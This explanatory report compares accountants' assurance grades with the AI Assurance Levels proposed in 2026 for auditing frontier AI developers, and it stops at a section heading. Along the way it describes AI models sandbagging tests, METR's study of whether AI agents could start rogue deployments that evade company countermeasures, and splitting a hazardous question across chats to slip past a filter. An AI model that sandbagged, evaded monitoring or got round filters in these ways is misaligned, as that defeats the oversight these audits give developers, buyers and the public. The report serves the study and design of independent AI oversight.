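# Assurance levels and independence standards for AI safety reports

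## Audit, review and compilation: how accountants grade assurance

In an AI safety report, a company that builds AI systems explains how it tested a system for dangerous behaviour, what it found, and why it thinks the system is safe enough to release. The best-known kind is the system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to describe the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Frontier developers, the companies whose general-purpose systems are at or near the most capable level, publish a lot of this material. Customers, investors, insurers and policymakers often have little else to rely on.

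The developer usually writes the report about its own system. The report may still be accurate, but a reader cannot tell from the text how much checking was done. Suppose it contains the claim "our filter blocks at least 95% of hazardous requests", where the filter is software that stops dangerous requests from getting an answer. The sentence would read the same whether an outside team had rerun every test behind that number or an engineer had copied it from a slide. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent checks on the leading AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) complain that public safety information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test. They add that it usually does not let outsiders judge whether the results generalise, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

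Company accounts have the same defect, because the figures don't show whether anyone checked them. The accounting profession deals with this by grading the work an outside accountant does and requiring the accountant to state the grade. An audit gives the most assurance, a review gives less, and a compilation gives none. "Assurance" here means a conclusion by someone other than the report's author that is based on evidence measured against stated criteria and raises readers' confidence in the report.

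### What makes an assurance engagement

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the rules that much of the profession follows. It has separate standards for company accounts. Most other subjects, such as a company's statement that it obeyed a particular law, fall under the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). Sustainability reports will move to a new standard, ISSA 5000, for reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, according to the IAASB's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). The IAASB (2025) confirmed in a fact sheet that ISAE 3000 stays in use for the remaining non-financial subjects, so it covers a claim about an AI filter.

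*We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) argues that people designing AI audits keep reworking questions that ISAE 3000 settled long ago, such as how to structure independence and what makes an assurance report credible. Shea Brown writes for BABL AI, an AI audit firm with an obvious interest in that conclusion. Still, the standard's structure carries over to AI with little difficulty, except on the question of what to measure.

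In an assurance engagement a practitioner gathers evidence in order to express a conclusion about the result of measuring something against criteria. The IAASB distinguishes five roles:

- The responsible party answers for the thing under examination. For the filter, that is the developer.
- The measurer or evaluator applies the criteria and produces the result, in this case the block rate.
- The engaging party agrees the terms of the work with the practitioner.
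- The practitioner collects evidence and signs the conclusion.
- The intended users make decisions on the strength of the result. They might be business customers, an insurer or a regulator.

The IAASB allows one organisation to hold several of these roles. For example, a developer that tests its own filter and then hires an outside firm to check the result is the responsible party, the measurer and the engaging party. But the practitioner cannot be the responsible party, the engaging party or an intended user, and the responsible party cannot be the only intended user. So a company's own safety team, however skilled and honest, cannot issue an assurance report on the company's filter.

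A practitioner can perform either an attestation engagement, which means checking measurements someone else made, or a direct engagement, which means making the measurements as well. An outside laboratory that attacked the filter with its own test set and reported the block rate would be performing a direct engagement, provided it also met the standard's other conditions.

Evidence must be sufficient in both quantity and quality, and the IAASB warns that more evidence may not make up for poor quality. The IAASB also says that evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from outside the company, when the practitioner observes something directly rather than inferring it or hearing about it, and when it was written down at the time rather than recalled later, though there are exceptions. For the filter, this roughly means that rerunning the requests is better than reading the developer's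 test logs, which is better than asking the engineers how the tests went.

The practitioner must give the conclusion in a written report whose title identifies it as an independent assurance report. The report must state the level of assurance, identify the criteria, summarise the work and state which independence rules the practitioner followed. The practitioner may use a badge or seal only if the written report is readily available wherever the symbol appears.

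### Criteria and materiality

Criteria are the benchmarks against which accountants evaluate a subject, and the IAASB requires them to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify. Brown gives the example that nobody can audit the claim "the system is fair", whereas an auditor can test a claim that selection rates across demographic groups stay within a defined tolerance under a named standard.

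The filter claim includes a number, but most of what a practitioner would need to check it is still undefined: which requests count as hazardous, who decides, whether a request counts as blocked if the model refuses half of it and answers the rest, and whether the requests come from real traffic over some month or from a list the developer wrote. Reliable criteria would lead two different practitioners to much the same block rate. Complete criteria would include anything likely to change a reader's decision, such as requests in languages other than English or requests that a user spreads over several messages. The criteria's neutrality is doubtful if the developer settled the definition of "hazardous" after seeing which requests got through.

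Practitioners may ordinarily presume that criteria are suitable when a law prescribes them or a recognised expert body issues them through a transparent process. They cannot presume this of criteria that a company devises for the occasion. Brown reports that most criteria for AI systems are still of this kind, so practitioners have to assess their suitability case by case. Where only part of a claim has suitable criteria, a practitioner can give assurance on that part alone, and may need to state in the report that the assurance does not cover the rest.

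Under the IAASB's rules, criteria that are unsuitable for an audit are also unsuitable for a review, so a company cannot solve the problem by buying a cheaper grade of assurance. If nobody can define "hazardous", accountants should not issue an assurance report of any grade on the filter.

A misstatement or omission is material if, alone or together with others, it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the intended users. Suppose the filter blocks 94.8% of hazardous requests rather than 95%. Many customers would not care about the difference, but it may well be material if 95% is the threshold in a regulation or in the developer's own published policy, because the IAASB tells practitioners to consider deviations from a benchmark and effects on legal compliance as well as the size of the error. A true claim can also omit something material. A filter that blocks 97% of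 hazardous requests on average might stop only half of those about nerve agents, and a reader who learned this might decide quite differently.

Materiality is the same for an audit and a review because it depends on what readers need. A reviewer looks for errors of the same size as an auditor does, but does less work to find them.

### Audit: reasonable assurance

Accountants use the word "audit" only for historical financial statements and call the equivalent grade for other subjects "reasonable assurance". People who write about AI use the word more loosely. Brundage and colleagues, for instance, apply it to any rigorous third-party check of a frontier developer based on deep access to non-public information, and they sort these checks into their own four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. Readers therefore can't tell from the word "audit" on an AI document which of the accountants' grades,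 if any, it would meet.

In accounting, the practitioner must reduce engagement risk to an acceptably low level. This is the risk of signing an inappropriate conclusion when the statement is materially wrong. The IAASB divides it into inherent risk (how prone the statement is to error before any checks), control risk (the chance that the company's own checks miss the error) and detection risk (the chance that the practitioner's procedures miss it). The practitioner directly influences only detection risk.

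In outline, the practitioner first learns enough about the subject to assess where a material misstatement could arise. The practitioner then evaluates the design of the relevant internal controls, which are the company's own arrangements for getting the figure right, and confirms by doing more than asking staff that the company has put them in place. The next step is to design tests that address the risks. If the practitioner plans to rely on a control, they must also gather evidence that it works in operation. When new evidence contradicts the original risk assessment, the practitioner revises both the assessment and the plan.

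For the filter, this could mean checking that the developer's request logs are complete, drawing a random sample from them, and having specialists who do not work for the developer label which requests are hazardous. The practitioner would run those requests through the filter, confirm that the tested version is the one users get, and check who can change its settings and whether anyone records the changes.

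An audit ends in a positive statement. The IAASB's model wording for a compliance case is "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law". For the filter, the practitioner would give an opinion that the developer's statement about its block rate is fairly stated in all material respects. If one matter is wrong but the error is not pervasive, the practitioner gives a qualified conclusion, with an "except for". If a material error is pervasive, the practitioner gives an adverse conclusion. If the practitioner could not get the evidence, and the gap might be both material and pervasive, the practitioner should disclaim any conclusion or, where the law allows, withdraw.

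Even a clean audit opinion does not provide certainty, because auditors test selectively, rely on judgement, and mostly work with evidence that is persuasive rather than conclusive. An opinion about a process also ordinarily covers only the period examined, not whether the process will keep working. This limitation is modest for company accounts but more serious for AI systems because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, changes to a model or the software around it can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks.

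The ethics code the IAASB relies on requires practitioners to be independent both in mind and in appearance, so an honest practitioner with a large shareholding in the developer would still not qualify as independent. The code also covers loans, family ties, recent employment with the client, gifts, and selling other services to the client.

A practitioner who lacks technical knowledge may use an expert, and an AI engagement would probably need several. The practitioner has to evaluate the expert's competence and objectivity, understand enough of the field to judge the work, and remain solely responsible for the conclusion. The IAASB (2026) amended its standards in January to match new ethics provisions on external experts. Using experts matters for AI because, as Brown observes, the people best placed to test AI systems often lack deep training in assurance, and trained assurance practitioners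 often don't have the technical skill.

### Review: limited assurance

A reviewer does less work than an auditor. Under the IAASB's rules, the reviewer must still understand the subject and identify areas where a material misstatement is likely, but may rely mainly on questions to staff and on analytical procedures, which are comparisons to check whether figures look plausible. The reviewer may examine fewer items, use quarterly data where an auditor would want monthly data, and check whether trends point in the expected direction with less precision than an audit requires. In some cases, the reviewer need not test controls at all.

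A reviewer might assess the filter without sending it any requests. They might interview the engineers who built the test set, compare block rates across months and model versions, ask about any sudden jump, and check whether the published figure matches the developer's summary of its own results.

The reviewer words the conclusion negatively, reporting that, based on the work done, "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the statement is materially wrong. Someone who had checked nothing could truthfully write the same sentence, so how useful it is depends on how thoroughly the reviewer looked. The IAASB therefore requires the reviewer to summarise the procedures, ordinarily in more detail than an auditor would, and to state that the assurance is "substantially lower" than in a reasonable assurance engagement. Readers may still not notice the difference between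 the reviewer's wording and an auditor's.

The level of assurance a review gives can also vary widely, from a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential" to just short of an audit. Two proper reviews of the same filter could therefore differ enormously in effort, which is a good reason to read the summary of work before the conclusion.

Two rules keep a review from becoming a formality. A reviewer who finds signs of a material error has to do further work until the doubt is resolved either way. Missing evidence is also not a valid reason for a company to switch from an audit to a review. The IAASB accepts a change in users' needs, or a misunderstanding about the job, as grounds for changing the engagement, but it expressly rejects an inability to get enough evidence. A developer that refused its auditor access to the filter's logs could not then settle for a review. If the developer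 announced the restriction in advance, and the practitioner thought it would make any conclusion impossible, the practitioner would have to turn the engagement down unless the law required it.

A reviewer must be as independent as an auditor. The lower grade reflects less work, and the practitioner's loyalties get no discount.

### Compilation, preparation and the developer's own report

In a compilation, an accountant helps management put information into proper form. The international rules are in *International Standard on Related Services 4410 (Revised)*, from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC). The practitioner works from the records and explanations that management supplies and has no duty to verify them. The practitioner's report explains the practitioner's role and may not express any opinion or conclusion. The standard is meant for financial information, but practitioners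 may adapt it to non-financial information, so a compilation of AI test results is conceivable.

Compilers do have some duties regarding accuracy. IFAC requires them to read the finished product with their knowledge of the business in mind, and to tell management if the records look incomplete or inaccurate. They must propose corrections if the result would be materially misstated or misleading, and withdraw if management refuses to make them. Suppose an accountant compiling the filter results noticed that the developer's logs showed a block rate of 91% but the draft table showed 95%. The accountant would have to raise the discrepancy, and withdraw if the developer refused to correct it, but would not have to check whether the logs were right.

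The international standard does not require accountants who perform compilations to be independent. Its definition of the relevant ethical requirements leaves out the independence sections of the ethics code, so, as ICPAU's *ISRS 4410*, guidance from Uganda's institute of certified public accountants, states, the practitioner need not be independent of the client.

American rules are a little stricter. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) issues Statements on Standards for Accounting and Review Services (SSARS) for work on the unaudited accounts of companies that are not publicly traded. Accountants who compile such accounts must determine whether they are independent of the client. If they are not, they may still do the job but must say so in the report; a checklist from the software firm Caseware places this disclosure in a final paragraph. According to the Journal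 of Accountancy, for more than 30 years accountants had to disclose a lack of independence but could not give the reasons. A revision that took effect in 2010 let them explain.

When the AICPA redrafted these rules, 11 of the 92 commenters wanted compilation and preparation reclassified so that accountants would no longer have to determine their independence, according to Journal of Accountancy. The drafters kept this requirement for compilations. Journal of Accountancy's *A bright line in SSARSs* (2014) explains that they also cut the standard compilation report to one paragraph without headings so that it would look different from an audit or review report. Audits and reviews still require independence, and a compiler who lacks it must disclose that, according to Surgent's (2026) slides for a professional training course.

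The same redraft created a service below compilation, called preparation, in which the accountant draws up the statements and issues no report. The accountant does not have to determine whether he or she is independent, but every page must carry a notice saying at least that "no assurance is provided". According to Journal of Accountancy, an accountant who cannot put the notice on every page must either issue a separate disclaimer or perform a compilation. The AICPA's Michael Glynn told The Progressive Accountant that the notice was there to keep users from thinking an accountant was providing assurance.

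In the framework that accompanies ISAE 3000, the IAASB also tells practitioners who report on non-assurance work to avoid inappropriate use of the words "assurance", "audit" or "review", and any statement that a reader could reasonably mistake for an assurance conclusion. In *AT Section 101*, the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of public companies in the United States, similarly calls for other reports to be clearly distinguishable from assurance reports.

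These standards bind accountants. A software company writing its own system card is not a practitioner, so the standards don't require it to print a notice on each page or limit its use of the word "review". Its report also ranks below every grade described so far. Even for a compilation, an outside professional has to read the result and withdraw if they know the figures are misleading. A self-produced safety report need not involve any such outside reader.

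The grades reflect how thoroughly a report was checked, not how accurate it is. A careful developer's unaided report may contain fewer errors than a careless developer's report that a practitioner has reviewed, but an outsider cannot tell which kind of developer wrote a given report. The IAASB also allows separate conclusions, at different levels of assurance, on different parts of a report. A developer could in principle publish a safety report with an audited block rate, a reviewed account of its security practices, and other sections that nobody outside the company had examined, so long as readers could see which was which.

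### How many tests would the filter claim need?

An auditor who wanted to test the 95% figure by sampling would have to decide how many requests to try. The arithmetic is short. Suppose the filter is just barely not good enough, so that it blocks a random hazardous request with probability 0.95 at best. The chance that it blocks all of *n* independent random requests is then at most 0.95 to the power *n*. To be 95% confident, in the statistician's sense, the auditor wants a filter that bad to pass no more than 5% of the time:

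0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4

So 59 requests with no failures are enough. Stronger claims need much larger samples. For a filter claimed to block 99.9% of hazardous requests, the same formula with 0.999 in place of 0.95 gives 2,995. The required sample size is roughly three divided by the failure rate the auditor wants to rule out.

These figures assume zero failures. If one request gets through, the auditor needs 93 tests in total to support the 95% claim with the same confidence. A filter that blocks 99% of hazardous requests would pass 59 tests without a miss only about 55% of the time, so an auditor who stopped at 59 would often fail to confirm the 95% claim even though the filter exceeds it.

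Accountants do not define the grades by confidence percentages, such as 95% for an audit and 70% for a review. The level of assurance is "not ordinarily susceptible to quantification", in the IAASB's words, and weighing risks is a matter of judgement, not precise measurement. A sound reason for this is that the 59 tests address only sampling error. They do not account for mislabelled requests, incomplete logs, a filter that the developer tuned for the week of the test, or tests run on the wrong version of the software. AI systems add a complication, since the same request can get a different response on a second try. Brown concludes that there is no settled answer yet to how many inferences, meaning single runs of a model, make a sufficient sample.

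A more serious problem is that the formula assumes requests are drawn at random, and attackers don't choose theirs that way. Even if they did, 59 attempts would give them a 95% chance of getting at least one request through a filter that blocks exactly 95% of requests, independently each time. Real attackers do better because they notice which phrasings work and build on them. An insurer may therefore learn little from an accurate block rate on ordinary traffic about what a determined person could extract in an afternoon.

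A larger sample would not fix this, because the weakness is in the criteria. For a reader worried about deliberate misuse, relevant criteria would have to describe an adversary, for instance by specifying the testers' skill, the hours they get and what counts as a successful break-in. The resulting statement would describe how the filter held up against that effort, and might not include the 95% figure.

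## The four AI Assurance Levels proposed in 2026

The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 depend on both what an auditor is allowed to see and how much testing the auditor does. A financial auditor can normally see the client's books, so the assurance depends on how thoroughly the auditor examines them, but outside testers of frontier AI have rarely had comparable access. Brundage and colleagues report that in late 2025 most of these testers had the same access as ordinary users, and that assessments seldom lasted more than a few weeks. The top levels are intended for cases where a company may be trying to cheat.

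The paper appeared with the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit think tank that Miles Brundage co-founded after seven years at OpenAI. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports that AVERI wants to shape audit standards and policy, not sell audits, though Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it plans some pilots. The paper has 48 authors, not all of whom endorse every claim. Some work at METR and Apollo Research, which test frontier models and would be natural candidates to do the audits the paper describes.

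An AI Assurance Level (AAL) indicates how far a sceptical outsider can rely on an auditor's conclusion. It is not a safety rating, since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

### Abstraction errors

An auditor can be right about what they examined and still mislead readers about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating a part, or a simplified version, as if it were the whole. They describe four ways it can happen, and all four could apply to the filter from the previous section, which supposedly blocks 95% of hazardous requests.

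Developers rarely run a single model. Suppose an auditor confirms the 95% figure for the public chatbot, but the company also supplies one large customer with a weaker filter, and its own engineers use a version with no filter. The finding is true of the chatbot, but a reader who applied it to the whole company would commit the error of *portfolio blindness*.

*Configuration drift* occurs when the system changes after the test, or when the auditor tested a set-up that users never got. An engineer might relax the filter because it was blocking too many chemistry students, or connect the model to a new search tool. Either change might alter the block rate even though the model itself is the same.

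A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. The proposal's term for this is *non-compositional safety*. For example, a user might split one hazardous question into five innocent ones, ask each in a separate chat, and combine the answers, even though the filter worked as designed every time. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk low even when a model has worrying abilities.

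*Boundary mismatch* occurs when an auditor examines a well-protected part of a system but not a weaker part. The filter, for example, is software wrapped around the model. A thief who copied the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, could run it without the filter, which would then protect nobody, whatever its block rate. Such a theft is plausible, since the paper reports that at least two frontier companies have had AI research secrets stolen.

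Under the proposed remedy, auditors would examine the company as a whole, including its computing hardware and its governance (who decides what, and under which incentives) as well as its models and systems. Hardware matters partly because a gap in a company's records of its computing power may point to an undisclosed model. Knowing who wrote a document, and what that person stood to gain, helps an auditor judge how much to trust it.

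### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Auditors need permission to see most of this. With *black-box* access, an auditor can send inputs to a system and read its outputs, much as a customer does. *Grey-box* access adds a partial view of what happens in between, which may include the chain of thought (the reasoning steps a model writes before answering), the probabilities the model assigned to different words, or some of its internal activity. An auditor with *white-box* access can also inspect the model's weights, architecture and all of its internal activity.

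Brundage and colleagues add a separate category, *outside-the-box* access, which covers training data, source code, logs, internal documents and special versions of the model, such as a "helpful-only" model that lacks most of the usual safeguards.

A black-box tester who gets a refusal may not know whether the filter stopped the request or the model declined it. A tester who can switch the filter off can find out, and can also see what the model would have said. The chain of thought might reveal that the model recognised the request as a test. None of this would show that the company runs the same filter for every customer. To check that, the tester would need to examine logs and talk to staff.

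The paper's glossary lists the chain of thought as grey-box, but its table of levels puts it under black-box access at AAL-1. The clearer difference between the two levels is that auditors get logs, decision records and interviews at AAL-2.

Developers have reason to hesitate, since giving auditors access could expose trade secrets or model weights. The proposal suggests letting auditors work on company premises or on monitored company laptops. A more technical option is a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer where auditors can run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but so far only with small systems that the public doesn't use.

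### What happens at each level

The table gives the authors' estimates as of January 2026. They attach "very high uncertainty" to the costs.

| Level | Duration | Cost | Who audits | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | One organisation or a small team | Possible already |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | $1 million or more | Accredited organisations under a lead auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
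| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Several accredited auditors, whom the company does not pay | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Accredited lead auditors and specialists, probably with government involvement | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

At **AAL-1**, the auditors examine one system. They query several versions of it through an API, the interface that lets other software use a model, and can turn the safety filters on and off. The company gives them an overview of its safeguards, an organisation chart and written statements about how it trained the model. The auditors run their own tests for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and do some red-teaming, which means attacking the system as a hostile user would. They also interview key staff about who reports to whom.

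The proposal's sample conclusion for a three-week engagement is "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". Auditors at this level can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, basic safeguard failures, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documentation. They rely largely on what the company tells them and would miss abilities that take skill to draw out, staff who ignore the written procedures, undisclosed systems, and anything the company deliberately hides.

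The paper describes METR's review of an Anthropic risk report as one of the first AAL-1 audits. Kahn describes AAL-1 as similar to the outside tests that AI companies already commission, but the paper calls it the peak of current practice. An ordinary outside test, done in a few days with public access, would fall below AAL-1.

At **AAL-2**, auditors spend months examining one or more systems and the company's broader practices. They get grey-box access, samples of training and testing logs, records of how the company allocates computing power, and some of the training data. They can remove every safeguard. They read the company's unredacted safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. Staff in safety, security, policy and product teams answer their questions.

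With this material, the auditors rerun a sample of the company's own tests to check that staff ran them as described. They use the model's internals to look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. They also compare release checklists and decision records with what staff tell them. In the paper's example, the auditors conclude that they reproduced the company's results and that staff followed the required checks before release.

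Such an audit can expose negligence, cherry-picked results and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined. It could still miss secret training runs, sophisticated fraud and problems in areas the auditors didn't sample. The auditors assume that their samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Independence rules are stricter than at AAL-1. They include waiting periods for people who move between company and auditor, limits on how much an auditor can rely on one client, and public terms of engagement.

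At **AAL-3**, every activity of the company is in scope unless someone gives a reason to exclude it. Auditors have white-box access to all models and may examine any system or decision, interview anyone relevant, and read internal messages about safety and security. They review large training runs and releases as they happen, while software monitors the models for changes in behaviour. They also track the company's use of computing power (compute accounting), so that a large hidden training run would leave a gap in the figures.

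A typical conclusion would be that the auditors can see all major training runs and deployments, and that no hidden run exceeds an agreed size. At this level they should catch most concealment and corner-cutting. They would still be vulnerable to a company corrupting the monitoring system, several parties colluding, or someone tampering with chips in the supply chain. They assume that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. An oversight body receives the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit.

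**AAL-4**, described as "treaty-grade", borrows from arms control because it is meant to work even if the company takes every opportunity to cheat. It is intended for uses such as an agreement between the United States and China on basic safety standards.

Chips would supply signed evidence of their identity and state, and the computer systems would keep logs that nobody could alter unnoticed. Inspectors would arrive unannounced and take some chips apart to look for tampering. Separately chosen teams would check the same facts, insiders could earn bounties for reporting hidden computing power, and other experts would try to break the verification system. The auditors could then confirm, for instance, that a company had obeyed agreed limits on retraining its models for dangerous tasks, even allowing for attempts at evasion. According to the proposal, only wholly new evasion techniques and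 unknown flaws in long-studied cryptography should escape the auditors. Some auditors may need security clearances, and several countries may want representatives on the team.

The two upper levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, are hard to reach mainly because an auditor has to show that nothing important is missing. Even a small act can have large consequences, and the authors' example is someone carrying model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, which they tentatively defined as those whose systems were, at some point in the past year, within three months of the best available.

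Money and people are further limits. According to Kahn, AVERI was seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff and two years of operations. That is $6.5 million a year, so a single AAL-3 engagement might cost about as much as running the institute for a year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluations of frontier AI. They add that automation could cut costs, but auditors may need more computing power as the stakes rise, which could cancel the saving.

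### How the levels reduce abstraction errors

The paper does not match each level to each error, but the methods suggest how protection grows. An AAL-1 auditor who studies only the public chatbot has almost no defence against portfolio blindness. At AAL-2, computing records may point to other important models, though the auditor still relies on samples. Compute accounting at AAL-3 should reveal any large model the company has not disclosed, and inspections at AAL-4 are meant to find smaller ones.

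Boundary mismatch shrinks in a similar way. AAL-2 auditors can catch basic security failures, AAL-3 auditors verify all the important security procedures, and AAL-4 inspectors visit the buildings. AAL-2 auditors address non-compositional safety by examining the safeguards around the model as well as the model itself, including some safeguards that operate across many users' accounts. AAL-3 auditors verify every material part of the company's safety case, which should say how the pieces work together.

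Configuration drift is harder to handle. AAL-2 auditors are supposed to confirm that the company deploys the same model they tested, using a statistical signature, a pattern in the outputs that identifies a particular model. But the paper also says researchers have done little work on whether outsiders can detect changes to other parts of a system, such as its input and output filters. An auditor might correctly confirm that the model was unchanged the week after an engineer had loosened the filter, which is the change that matters most for the 95% claim. AAL-3 auditors would rely on continuous monitoring and downgrade their findings after any material change.

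### Had anyone completed an AAL-2 audit by late 2026?

As of early December 2026, no audit labelled AAL-2 seems to be public. One may have taken place privately, since evaluators usually work under confidential contracts.

The nearest candidate is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR asked whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against the companies' countermeasures.

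METR's assessment goes well beyond AAL-1 in scope. It covered companies' internal use of AI, where portfolio blindness is a particular danger, and the companies had no right to approve the public report. But the assessment window lasted one month, whereas AAL-2 takes several. Any company could also have withdrawn partway through without the public learning of it, and each could redact information about itself.

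METR says its need for good relations with the companies sometimes led it to leave out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It stands by its conclusions, and the executive summary does not assign the exercise an AAL. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the exercise the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk to date. If that is right, the best public work of the first half of 2026 still fell short of AAL-2 on duration and probably on independence.

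On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside organisations whose staff would work within the company. Depending on the task, these assessors can get model checkpoints (versions saved at different stages of training), source code and training data, and can talk with researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Some of this access goes beyond what auditors would typically get at AAL-2.

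But each organisation has a specific assignment. Transluce, for example, looks for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees. She also says none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, and that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations. The assessors' reports are not out yet, so it is too early to judge their work.

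On a strict reading, an AAL-2 audit may not have been possible, because the proposal calls for accredited auditors but also recommends creating a programme to accredit them. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* still called for a body to provide accreditation. The proposal's readiness date for AAL-2 looks optimistic, though more because of missing institutions than missing technology.

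### Comparison with the accountants' grades

The names of the levels only partly match accountants' terms. Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 "limited assurance", the accountants' term for a review. Their glossary equates AAL-2 with "reasonable assurance", the accountants' term for an audit, but elsewhere they call it "moderate". If AAL-2 is equivalent to an audit, AAL-3 and AAL-4 would be above anything accountants offer. Brundage and colleagues want these extra levels because they think financial audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud.

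The similarities are clearest in the sample conclusions. At AAL-1, the auditors report that they found no evidence of a problem, much as an accountant does after a review, while at AAL-2 they positively confirm something. But AAL-1 differs from an accounting review because the team tests the system directly, which a reviewer of accounts might never do.

Accountants can also give their highest grade to a very narrow claim. If an accounting firm spent six months checking only the filter's block rate, with proper criteria and full access to the logs, it could issue a reasonable assurance opinion on that rate. It is unclear which AAL the same work would earn. The depth of checking might suit AAL-2 or higher, but the firm would have learned almost nothing about the rest of the company, and higher AALs are tied to broader coverage.

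Accountants must be as independent for a review as for an audit, but the independence requirements for AI auditors are looser at AAL-1 than at higher levels. Readers of an AAL-1 report therefore have to allow for both less checking and possibly closer ties between the auditor and the company. The paper gives no specific reason for the looser requirements at AAL-1.

Deeper access also does not fix bad criteria. The 2026 proposal recommends predefined criteria, like those used in accounting, but acknowledges that no widely accepted and sufficiently detailed set exists for frontier AI. An auditor could have white-box access for years and still be measuring a filter against a definition of "hazardous" that another auditor would reject.

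The proposal concedes that AAL-1 engagements would not qualify as audits under some other professions' standards, but includes them because they still provide meaningful evidence beyond a company's own assessment. This is a better reason to value the work than to call it an audit, since many readers will assume the word means what it does in accountancy.

AAL-1 is the lowest level. The proposal rules out a company's internal audit department as insufficiently independent, so a system card that a company produces itself gets no AAL. It also gets no label telling readers this, like the accountants' notice that "no assurance is provided". A document without an AAL could therefore be a company's summary of its own tests, or it could be something like METR's pilot, which involved four companies and a good deal of confidential information. An "AAL-0" for reports that no outsider had checked would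 be a simple way to distinguish them, provided companies agreed to print it.

### Can one number carry all this?

The proposal uses a single scale because people need audits for different purposes. An insurer pricing a policy for a chatbot can accept more uncertainty than a government checking whether a rival has kept a treaty. If there were only one kind of audit, it would be too weak for the government or too expensive for the insurer. A short scale also gives readers a quick idea of what an auditor could not check, and gives buyers a level to require. For example, a health ministry could require AAL-2 before buying an AI system.

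The scale makes most sense as a ranking of what a reader must still take on trust. At AAL-1 the reader must largely trust the company's statements. At AAL-2 the reader must trust that the company isn't actively deceiving its auditors, and at AAL-3 that the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest. At AAL-4 the reader must trust little beyond well-studied cryptography and the designers' ability to foresee tricks. These assumptions come close to forming a single ranking, and access, scope and independence are means of reaching higher levels.

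Real engagements reach different levels on different features. METR's pilot had the scope of AAL-2 or better but the duration of AAL-1, and its terms let companies withdraw quietly. OpenAI's embedded assessors may have deep access to a small part of the company. The paper lists what auditors typically get at each level but gives no rule for such mixed cases. If the strongest feature set the level, a company could advertise AAL-3 after showing its model weights to a friendly team for two weeks. Using the weakest feature seems safer, but METR's pilot would then get the same level as a three-week test of one chatbot.

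A single engagement can also support some conclusions more strongly than others. If an AAL-1 team breaks the filter, readers can be fairly sure that it is breakable. They learn much less if the team fails for three weeks, because a better-funded attacker might succeed. Accountants can attach different levels of assurance to different conclusions in the same report, and AI auditors would do well to adopt this practice.

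More access may also add less confidence than the scale implies. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who co-wrote the paper, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results become more variable as evaluators move from a model to a whole system to several interacting agents. "It's a mess," she says. The higher AALs require evaluators to broaden their scope in this way. These levels would help a great deal when a company hides things, but less when tests poorly predict how a system will behave in the world, because an AAL-3 auditor could see everything the company knows and still be unable to predict this.

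Besides the assurance level, Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope and explain any exclusions, including those caused by a company refusing access. They recommend that governments require audits before buying AI systems, with the assurance level, the set of risks covered and the auditor's accreditation as separate conditions. They describe their levels as preliminary sketches that need a more rigorous definition. Until they have one, a buyer who sees "AAL-2" on a report should ask which systems the auditors examined, and for how long, before giving the level much weight.

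## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes long documents arguing that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. Since 2025 it has let METR, the nonprofit that ran the four-company pilot, examine some of these documents and publish criticism. METR calls the results "reviews" in the everyday sense, not the accounting sense.

### The 2025 review of the sabotage report

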